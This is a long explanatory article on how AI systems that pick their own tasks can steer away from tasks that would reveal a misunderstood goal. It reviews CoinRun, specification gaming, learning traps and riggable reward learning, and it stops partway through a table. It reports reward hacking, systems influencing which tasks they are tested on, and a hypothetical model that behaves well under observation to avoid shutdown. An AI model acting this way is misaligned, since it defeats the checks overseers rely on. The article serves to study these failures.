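# How AI systems that choose their own tasks can avoid revealing a misunderstood goal

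## What does it mean for a choice of tasks to hide a misunderstood goal?

Designers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The goal a system learns this way may differ from the one its designers intended. It may produce the right behaviour on nearly every task the system has met and the wrong behaviour on a few others. Results on the ordinary tasks look the same under either goal.

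In older experiments, researchers chose which tasks the system attempted. In many current set-ups, a teaching program, a second AI model, the users or the system itself chooses, often based on how earlier tasks went. If these choices steer the system away from tasks where the intended goal and the system's own goal call for different behavior, it can build up a long record of success while its goal stays wrong. Researchers have studied parts of this process separately, but no known study shows a failure staying hidden because a system with a known wrong goal chose its own tasks freely.

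### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

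The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, here reaching the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that leads to the same behaviour on most tasks seen so far, here moving right. A *distinguishing task* is one on which pursuing the proxy goal gives a clearly worse result by the standard of the intended goal, such as a level with the coin on a ledge off the direct route. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define distinguishing levels formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and point out that other levels never provide a training signal against the proxy. More levels with the coin at the end would therefore not have taught the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin rather than move right.

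Even finding out which proxy the agent had learned required a special task. "Move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same spot in every ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so a single agent contained two different proxies.

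"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. There is some evidence that describing behaviour this way helps predict what a system will do outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had trained on. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, one number per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often.

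Language models can go wrong in much the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problem. On 135 new problems with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right after this training, compared with 82% without it, and chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models from the Qwen2.5 family kept their accuracy. Several of the affected models often reached the correct number in their written reasoning but chose A anyway. A habit of choosing A may not count as a goal, but it poses the same problem for task choice, because only questions whose correct answer is B, C or D can distinguish a model that solves the problem from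 one that always chooses A.

### When the reward itself is wrong

CoinRun's reward was correct, whereas a *misspecified reward* is a training signal that scores the wrong thing. For *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around 60 cases of the behaviour that results. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, an agent steering a boat in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting the same targets for points. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the boat kept catching fire and crashing and never needed to finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

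Langosco and colleagues distinguish *goal misgeneralization* from the exploitation of a misspecified reward by how much reward the agent gets. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward gets a high reward for doing the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a proxy goal even though the training signal was correct, then pursues that goal competently in new situations and gets a low reward.

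The choice of tasks can hide goal misgeneralization that the existing score would otherwise reveal. The CoinRun agent earns nothing when it runs past a coin, so the error would show up in an automatic record as soon as somebody put the agent on a level where this happens. Task choice matters less when the reward is misspecified, because the error doesn't lower the score even on the right task. The Lego agent would earn its reward on any number of further stacking tasks, and only a person looking at the blocks would notice anything wrong.

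In real cases, it is not always clear whether the choice of training tasks hid a misunderstood goal or the training signal itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps its training had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" served as a proxy for being helpful and harmless. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the signal was wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but concede that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

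### Who selects the tasks

The *task selector* is whatever determines which tasks a system attempts, and the *selection probability* is the chance that the system attempts a task it is offered. The most familiar selectors are people, such as test designers and users who bring their own work. Tasks can also be selected automatically by a *curriculum*, a rule that sets which training tasks come next, or a *router*, a component that assigns each request to a model or agent.

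The learner may also choose its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model invents its training tasks and solves them, and it is rewarded for proposing tasks it should learn from. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common version of this setup, in which a proposer writes a task and a solver attempts it several times. The proposer gets a higher reward when fewer attempts succeed, as long as some succeed and some fail. In the paper's coding experiments, the proposer and solver share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the system whose goal may be wrong also writes the tasks that could reveal the error.

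In a team of agents, who chooses the task can vary from one task to the next. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for the AI company's coding agent, describes teams in which a lead agent can assign tasks explicitly, or an agent that has finished its work can pick up the next unassigned task whose prerequisites are complete.

### Accident, reward and purpose

A selector can keep distinguishing tasks away for different reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

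*Accidental selection* can happen without any motive to conceal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into it while measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers. The developers submitted their own tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR judged its estimate of the speedup likely too low.

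Users' choices can have a similar effect on a model's apparent ability. On METR's fixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at work that takes a person about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data on real use, the equivalent figure was about 3.5 hours for requests through its API and about 19 hours on its chat site. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to users bringing tasks they are more confident will work. Users can also split a task into steps and correct the model along the way, so the gap reflects more than task selection. Neither study involves a misunderstood goal, so they support only one step of the argument, that freely chosen tasks can distort measured performance.

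A learner's own behaviour can also determine which situations it meets. Shah and colleagues built a small simulated world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. At first the agent was too clumsy to make trees scarce, so it didn't meet the situation in which "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" require different behaviour. Getting better at chopping served both goals. Once it had improved, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

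*Rewarded selection* occurs when a system's influence over its tasks raises its score in training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easier to predict. It doesn't need to plan to change its audience, since training may favour whichever versions score better. Similarly, a system that is rewarded for its success rate and has some influence over its tasks could earn more reward by meeting fewer tasks that it fails.

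*Deliberate selection* also requires the system to represent that its goal differs from the intended one and, for that reason, to avoid tasks that would reveal the difference. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that meets the first condition. It pursues an undesired goal, knows that its operators may shut it down if it acts badly, and behaves in training exactly as a well-aligned model would. Such a model might decline a revealing task, but it might equally accept the task and do it properly while somebody is watching. In that case, taking away its choice of tasks would not reveal its goal. A system that merely drifts away from revealing tasks has no similar way to hide its goal once somebody assigns it such a task.

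### A worked example

Suppose a system is offered 1,000 tasks. On 900 ordinary tasks, the proxy goal and the intended goal agree, and the system passes every one it attempts. The other 100 are distinguishing tasks, and it fails every one it attempts. It attempts 90% of the ordinary tasks and 9% of the distinguishing ones.

| Kind of task | Offered | Attempted | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 900 | 810 | 0 |
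| Distinguishing | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 819 | 9 |

The system failed in 9 of its 819 recorded attempts, a rate of 1.1%. If it had attempted every task, the rate would have been 10%. If an inspector draws 100 results independently, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100) at the 10% rate, but about 1 in 3 at the 1.1% rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the inspector needs 29 results at the 10% rate and 272 at the 1.1% rate.

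In general, let d be the share of distinguishing tasks among those on offer. Let s₁ and s₀ be the selection probabilities of distinguishing and ordinary tasks, and f₁ and f₀ the failure rates on each. Then

observed failure rate = [d·s₁·f₁ + (1 − d)·s₀·f₀] ÷ [d·s₁ + (1 − d)·s₀]

With f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 0, as in the example, the formula has a simpler form in odds:

observed odds of failure = true odds of failure × (s₁ ÷ s₀)

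The true odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The system is a tenth as likely to attempt a distinguishing task as an ordinary one, so the observed odds fall to 1 to 90. The size of this drop depends only on the ratio of the two selection probabilities. A system that attempted 9% of both kinds of task would turn down far more work, but it would fail 9 of its 90 attempts, which is the correct 10%.

The example assumes the system never fails an ordinary task, which makes the failures caused by its misunderstood goal easier to spot than in most real records. If the system also fails a tenth of the ordinary tasks it attempts, through plain mistakes, the record contains 90 failures, an observed failure rate of 11% against a true rate of 19%. Only 9 of the 90 result from the misunderstood goal, and an inspector would still have to recognise which ones.

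### When selection can hide a wrong goal

The arithmetic assumes the system already has a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues give two prerequisites for acquiring one through goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because complex environments contain many proxies, but not sufficient. Whether a system learns the proxy also depends on which goal its design and training method make easier to learn.

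Selection must also depend on something that correlates with the distinguishing tasks. The selector need not detect those tasks as such. It could respond to difficulty, length, unfamiliarity or a history of low scores, if distinguishing tasks tend to have that property. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) made the underlying point exact in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*. As *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) restates the result, the error of an average taken from a selected sample is a product of three terms:

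error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a case's inclusion and its outcome, f is the share of all cases in the sample, and σ is the spread of the outcomes. In the worked example f is 0.819, σ is 0.3 and ρ is about −0.63, which gives the shortfall of 8.9 percentage points. If ρ were zero, skipping tasks would shrink the sample without biasing the result. Collecting more data under the same biased selection does not remove the error, and Meng sums up the danger as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Correcting for the bias requires outside knowledge of how the selection worked.

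Finally, nobody else may be supplying the missing tasks. Even a few of them can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In their maze experiment, though, an agent that had to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region near that corner. Designers also have to anticipate the relevant variation, which Shah and colleagues regard as a core difficulty.

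Supplying the tasks late may not be enough either. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, and could make new preferences harder to learn. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps on questions with shuffled answers. Some models recovered, but in two of its three training runs, one small Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects.

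## How can a learner avoid the revealing tasks without intending to?

A learner that repeats what has gone well and drops what has gone badly will end up attempting few of the tasks it fails. It doesn't need to know why it fails them, or that they have anything in common. Most of the research on this process concerns people and firms, but the mechanism requires only a learner that acts on its own past results.

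### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) described the basic process and named it the hot stove effect. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) illustrates it with a weekly lecture series that is usually good. A newcomer happens to attend a boring talk, concludes that the series is boring and stops going, so the mistake lasts. If the series is usually boring and the newcomer happens to hear a brilliant talk, the newcomer comes back and soon learns that most of the talks are boring.

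The same thing happens to any learner that estimates an option's value from a few results, some of which are luck. If an early estimate is too high, the learner returns to the option, and further results bring the estimate down. If it is too low, the learner goes elsewhere and gathers no results that could raise it, so the errors that remain over time are underestimates.

Denrell and March found that this biases learners against risky and novel options, so a person or firm can look risk-averse without disliking risk. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias because the learner doesn't abandon an option so quickly after a bad start, but it also keeps the learner longer with options that really are poor.

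*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that a learner can form biased beliefs about an option just by trying it less often, without dropping it completely. In one example, a learner draws two results from an option with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise, it draws only one more. It then averages all the results.

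Suppose the first two results average +1, for a sum of 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more result follows, the expected final estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start has four times as much influence on the final estimate. Across all possible starts, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish with a negative one.

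Better statistics only partly solve the problem. A Bayesian learner combines its results with what it knew beforehand and gives small samples less weight. Denrell proved that such learners are right on average, but that most still underestimate an option if they sample it more after good results. In two examples, 53.4% and 57.7% of learners finished below the true average of all options. Their underestimates are mild, and fewer but more extreme overestimates balance them out.

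The bias shrinks as results accumulate. It reverses if the learner samples more after bad results, like a student who practises the hardest exercises.

### Learning traps

The hot stove effect starts with bad luck, but a learner can also get stuck with a false belief when every result is perfectly predictable. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied *learning traps*, which are false beliefs that survive extensive experience. In their main task, participants played beekeepers and chose whether to approach or avoid each cartoon bee they met. The bees varied in four features, such as having spots or stripes, which made 16 kinds. Bees with a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous, and all the others were friendly. Participants earned 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 points for approaching a dangerous one. Avoiding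 a bee left their score unchanged but gave them no information about that bee.

The best rule in this example is to avoid only bees with both spots and antennae. A simpler rule is to avoid all spotted bees. A player who follows the simpler rule never gets stung, but misses a third of the friendly bees and earns 8 points instead of 12 from each set of 16 bees. The player never finds out that the rule is wrong, because they never approach the spotted bees without antennae, which are friendly.

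In the 2018 study, about 20% of participants learned the full rule and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule, according to *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024). Those who followed a one-feature rule were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. Another group in the study found out what each bee was even when they avoided it, and most of them learned the full rule, according to *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021). In that paper's own replication, where participants got feedback only on the bees they approached, 39.1% fell into the trap.

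A version with three features was easier, but feedback still made a large difference. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025), 72% of participants with full feedback learned the full rule and 5.3% used a one-feature rule. When participants got feedback only on the bees they approached, 48% learned the full rule and 21.3% used a one-feature rule. The researchers then arranged the first 24 bees so that a single feature seemed to predict the early losses, and the share using a one-feature rule rose to 42.7%. A few early failures can therefore affect which items a learner samples much later.

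The trap depends on which items the learner gets feedback on, not just on how much feedback it gets. In a 2015 paper, Rich and Gureckis simulated learners that received feedback only on the items they approached. A second set of learners received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen items and developed no lasting bias. This result fits Meng's formula from the previous section.

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) found something similar in people. In its version of the task, young children expected unfamiliar objects to carry a penalty about as often as adults did, but they tried them anyway and learned the true rule better. When the researchers gave each group the kind of evidence the other had gathered, adults learned like children and children learned like adults.

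More practice didn't free the trapped learners. In one of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, 19 trapped participants went through a second learning phase alone, and none found the full rule. Another 25 could see the choices, but not the results, of a partner who followed the full rule, and about a third escaped.

### Why a proxy goal can get stuck in the same way

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for when greedy learners, which always pick the option with the highest estimated reward, get stuck on a worse option. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.5 and option B gives 0.8, but after a few unlucky tries the learner estimates that B gives only 0.2. The paper calls this mistaken picture, in which A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.2, a *decoy*. A is the best option in the decoy, and the decoy's value for A is correct. The learner therefore keeps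 choosing A, gets the average reward it expects, and never tries B again, which is the only way it could discover the mistake.

The paper proves that a greedy learner can recover from every unlucky start only when each inferior option's payoff shows that it is inferior. A learner that knew one of the two options pays at least 0.7 could tell from A's steady payoff of 0.5 that A wasn't the best. Without such knowledge, some early results will leave the learner stuck on an inferior option, and its expected losses will keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

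Ordinary tasks never provide evidence against a proxy goal, just as they never do against a decoy. But the learner with the decoy has a wrong estimate of B, which enough further tries would correct. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing on a distinguishing level every time. Its low estimate is accurate for its current behavior, and too low only compared with what it could earn by going for the coin. Repeating the task won't raise the estimate unless the agent behaves differently on one of the attempts. Denrell's reassurance that the bias fades with more samples therefore doesn't apply here. That conclusion follows from the mechanism, and none of these experiments tested it on an AI system with a known proxy goal.

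### A thousand rounds

A simple example shows how strong the effect could be. A learner with a proxy goal chooses between ordinary tasks, which give a reward of 1, and distinguishing tasks, which give a reward of 0 as long as it pursues the proxy. It tries each kind once and then chooses between them for 1,000 rounds. In a fixed fraction of rounds it chooses at random, and in the rest it picks the kind with the higher average reward so far. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard rule, known as ε-greedy, and uses 0.1 as a typical random fraction.

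Half of the learner's random choices lead to a distinguishing task if both kinds of task are equally likely to be chosen, but only a tenth do if the learner draws at random from a pool in which one task in ten is distinguishing.

| Fraction of random choices | Distinguishing tasks attempted, kinds equally likely | Distinguishing tasks attempted, one in ten in the pool |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
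| 0.01 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 |

These are expected numbers. Without random choices, the only sign of the wrong goal is the single failure from before the 1,000 rounds began.

Placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to improve Langosco and colleagues' agent. If the two kinds of task are equally likely, distinguishing tasks make up 5% of attempts at a random fraction of 0.1 and 0.5% at a random fraction of 0.01. This is only a rough comparison, because a randomly placed coin may still lie on the agent's usual route, and because the number of training levels matters as well as the share with randomly placed coins.

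Attempting distinguishing tasks may also not be enough to correct the learner's goal. Suppose the learner tries something other than its proxy in one out of ten attempts at these tasks, and that this always succeeds. It would succeed about 5 times in 1,000 rounds at a random fraction of 0.1, and about once in 2,000 rounds at 0.01. Whether so few successes would change its goal depends on how it learns. They would hardly change its choice of tasks, because the average for distinguishing tasks would rise only to about 0.1, far below 1.

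Many learners also explore less over time. Liquin and Gopnik point out that most algorithms for this problem concentrate exploration near the beginning. Suppose the chance of a random choice is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, and a random choice is equally likely to pick either kind of task. The learner then attempts fewer than four distinguishing tasks in 1,000 rounds, about half of them in the first 24. That may be too early if the learner is still too clumsy for its possible goals to diverge, as Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent was. Exploration bonuses, which give extra reward for trying what is new or uncertain, work differently from random choices.

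The example also assumes that the learner can tell the two kinds of task apart before it attempts them. If it has only a rough clue, it avoids more tasks than it needs to. Suppose all the distinguishing tasks are long, but half of the long tasks are ordinary. The average reward is then 0.5 for long tasks and 1 for short ones, so a greedy learner avoids all long tasks, including the ones it could do well. Similarly, trapped players in the bee game avoid every spotted bee.

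### Do language models choose this way?

Some experiments with games of repeated choice suggest that language models can drop options too early, though they may not follow a simple averaging rule. Chen and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on such games. The trained models earned more on average than the untrained ones and did about as well as standard algorithms, but they were more likely to fail badly early on because they stopped exploring too soon. Some had learned to imitate a rule that gives extra credit to rarely tried options. They often beat that rule on average, using variants of it that could give up on an option after poor short-term rewards.

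*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model without special training. When one of two options was clearly better, the models rarely went back to check the other. When the two were equally good, the models almost always started with the option labelled X, and early wins made them stay with it. So a preference with no basis in the rewards can also limit what a model finds out.

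However, *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that language models explored substantially more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones. The paper links this to the way rewards usually appear in the text that models learn from. How often a model returns to a kind of task may therefore depend partly on whether a failure scores 0 or −1, even if the gap between success and failure stays the same.

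In all of these games, models choose between options with different payoffs. The games show how models sample, but no model was known to have a proxy goal that the neglected option would have revealed.

### When the learner seeks the revealing tasks out

A learner avoids distinguishing tasks only if they score badly on the signal that guides its choices. In the 1,000-round example, suppose the reward is misspecified and distinguishing tasks give a reward of 2 when the learner pursues its proxy. After trying each kind of task once, the learner will choose distinguishing tasks in all 1,000 rounds if it never picks at random, in about 995 if it picks at random 1% of the time, and in about 950 if it does so 10% of the time.

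The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners is an example of this case. A learner like this reveals its error if somebody checks its behaviour as well as its score. If distinguishing and ordinary tasks give the same reward, the learner has no reason to prefer either, so its choice of tasks neither hides the error nor draws attention to it.

The signal may also be the learner's own prediction of how well it will do. The CoinRun agent, for instance, predicted the most reward just before the end wall. An agent that chose levels by such predictions could rate a level with the coin elsewhere as highly as any other, then attempt it and earn no reward. If it was still learning, its prediction would fall and it would start to avoid such levels, leaving a few failures early in its record. If its training had ended and its predictions no longer changed, it could keep choosing and failing those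 levels.

Li and colleagues' bee experiment provides some evidence that the direction of the error matters. In one version, they reversed the payoffs, so that most bees lost participants 1 point and only those with the special combination of features earned them 3. At the end, participants' odds of following the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as in the original version. The researchers attribute this to the extra attention people pay to losses.

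But reversing the payoffs also changed what happens to a player who uses the simple rule. In the original game, that player avoids good bees and never learns of the mistake. In the reversed game, the player approaches all the spotted bees and loses a point on half of them, and so keeps seeing that the rule is wrong. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of attention to losses.

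## When does training reward a system for steering what it is tested on?

A learner can drift away from certain tasks just because it did badly on them before, as in the hot stove effect. Training adds another reason to avoid tasks when a system's behaviour influences which ones it gets later and its score depends on those tasks. Whether the system learns to use that influence depends partly on details of the training method that seem to have little to do with task choice.

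### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A program that warns drivers of collisions causes such a shift, because drivers who heed the warnings crash less often. If a program learns to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, its inputs also shift, but the program didn't cause the change. Designers want the shift caused by the warnings, unlike the one in the first section's example of a recommender that changes its audience.

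An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from it otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, the incentive to memorise test answers is always present, because doing so would improve a model's test score. Researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

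Even when a training method reveals an incentive, a learner may fail to pursue it for lack of data or capacity, or by chance. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. To get clearer evidence, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

### A prediction test with a shortcut

In the test for supervised learning, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. A switch s, which is either 0 or 1, controls how much y₁ varies:

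y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²)  and  y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

next s = 0 if ŷ₂ > 0.5, otherwise 1

N(0, v) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the program's predictions for y₁ and y₂. The program's loss is its squared error, so the intended solution is to predict 0 for both numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the switch goes to 0, and y₁ is easy to predict in the next round because it is exactly 0.

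Predicting 0 for both y₁ and y₂ gives an expected loss of σ² + 1 per round. If the program keeps ŷ₂ just above 0.5, its expected loss on y₂ rises by about 0.25 but its loss on y₁ falls to zero, for a total of about 1.25. Steering therefore lowers the long-run loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round. The extra loss of 0.25 falls in that round and the reduction in loss comes only in the next, so training pulls ŷ₂ back towards 0 and the incentive, though present, stays hidden.

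*Population-based training* can reveal it. This method trains many learners side by side and compares them after a set number of steps. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In this test, learners were compared by their loss on the last of those steps. If a learner's ŷ₂ happened to be above 0.5 just before that step, its y₁ would be easy to predict, so it could beat learners that predicted y₂ better and be copied.

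Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the test, but those in large populations often failed it under population-based training, even though the loss function was the same.

### Playing against one's own past

In the test for reinforcement learning, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
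|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, while always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour here. Cooperating stands for any sacrifice an agent makes now to get easier conditions later.

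Plain learning passed again, but population-based training often failed. It failed more often with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which give the method more chances to copy that agent.

Some agents failed even with an interval of one step, when the method compares only current rewards. The payoffs may explain this. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns 0.5 in its first round, so the method copies it. From then on it earns −0.5 while the remaining cooperators earn 0, so the method starts to replace defectors with cooperators. Because an agent's current behaviour is correlated with its previous behaviour, selection can favour cooperators without taking future rewards into account.

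The researchers separated this effect from that of a longer time horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tested a learner with no outer loop. It kept an average reward for each action and followed the ε-greedy rule from the previous section, choosing at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Repeated cooperation usually earned it 0 and repeated defection −0.5, so its averages mixed the effect of the current action with that of the previous one.

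This last result needed a special starting point, with one artificial memory of defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without it, the learner always ended up defecting. With it, some runs kept cooperating for 50,000 steps. Even a learner this simple can therefore come to act in ways that improve its later inputs, although its rule takes only the current reward into account.

### Context swapping and the recommender

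Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. As long as there are more copies than steps in an interval, the next comparison happens before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learning in both unit tests, and all the ε-greedy learners passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

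It didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives. The recommender tries to predict which article the user will click and puts one at the top of the page. If that article interests the user, users of the same type become more likely to return. Seeing the article also increases their interest in its topic.

The researchers built this drift into the simulation, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Across 20 matched trials, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders whose accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than plain learning.

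With population-based training, context swapping did not significantly change the drift. Without population-based training, it mostly made learning harder. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because copies of the environment develop different audiences, so a recommender must make different predictions each time it moves to another copy.

The change in the audience most resembles task selection. If each user is a task, then when a type of user stops coming, the probability of selecting that kind of task falls to almost zero. The change in interests instead alters the correct answer to a task that still comes up.

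### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In these tests, the score stays the same. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that start out uncertain about their reward and learn it while they act. Such an agent can sometimes influence which goal it ends up with.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward is 10 for a banker and 1 for a doctor. The child can't change what a parent would answer, only which parent to ask. Whether this gives the child any control depends on what the child believes about the answers:

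| What the child believes | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Learning process |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both will say banker or both will say doctor, with equal chances | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

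A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it only discovers facts about the world. Let h be the full history of actions and observations, μ a possible world and R a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed link between worlds and reward functions, P(R | μ), satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

History then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. If the parents always agree, the agent learns the same fact from asking either one.

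A process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change which reward function it should expect to learn on average. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. For an unriggable process,

Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, meaning every rule for choosing actions, and this holds from any point in the history onwards. A process without this property is *riggable*. A child who knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor is in effect choosing a career by choosing a parent.

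If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the child can't shift the average by choosing whom to ask. But in the possible world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the correct answer is banker if the child asks the mother and doctor if the child asks the father. No fact about that world could make both answers correct, so the process is influenceable even though it is unriggable.

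Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that unriggability alone isn't enough. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white and earns a reward if white wins, or plays black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards but not the colours. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent does best by swapping the rewards and then losing on purpose, since losing at chess is much easier than winning.

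Riggable processes can lead to stranger choices. Suppose the mother will say banker, and asking her loses the child 1 point whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But asking the father would have been better by either career's own standard. An agent that behaves optimally under an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

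### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain their remedy, *counterfactual reward learning*. If an agent's goal is whatever reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence the goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. The designers can instead set the goal as whatever somebody *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

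The researchers compared the counterfactual agent with a standard learning agent in a small grid. Each agent started with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step subtracted 0.1 from its reward. The money was worth 10 if banker was the correct career, and the stethoscope was worth 1 if doctor was. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, and the counterfactual agent pursued whichever career she would name. The standard agent gave each career a weight of one half until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it got.

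| Parents' answers | Counterfactual agent | True reward | Standard agent | True reward |
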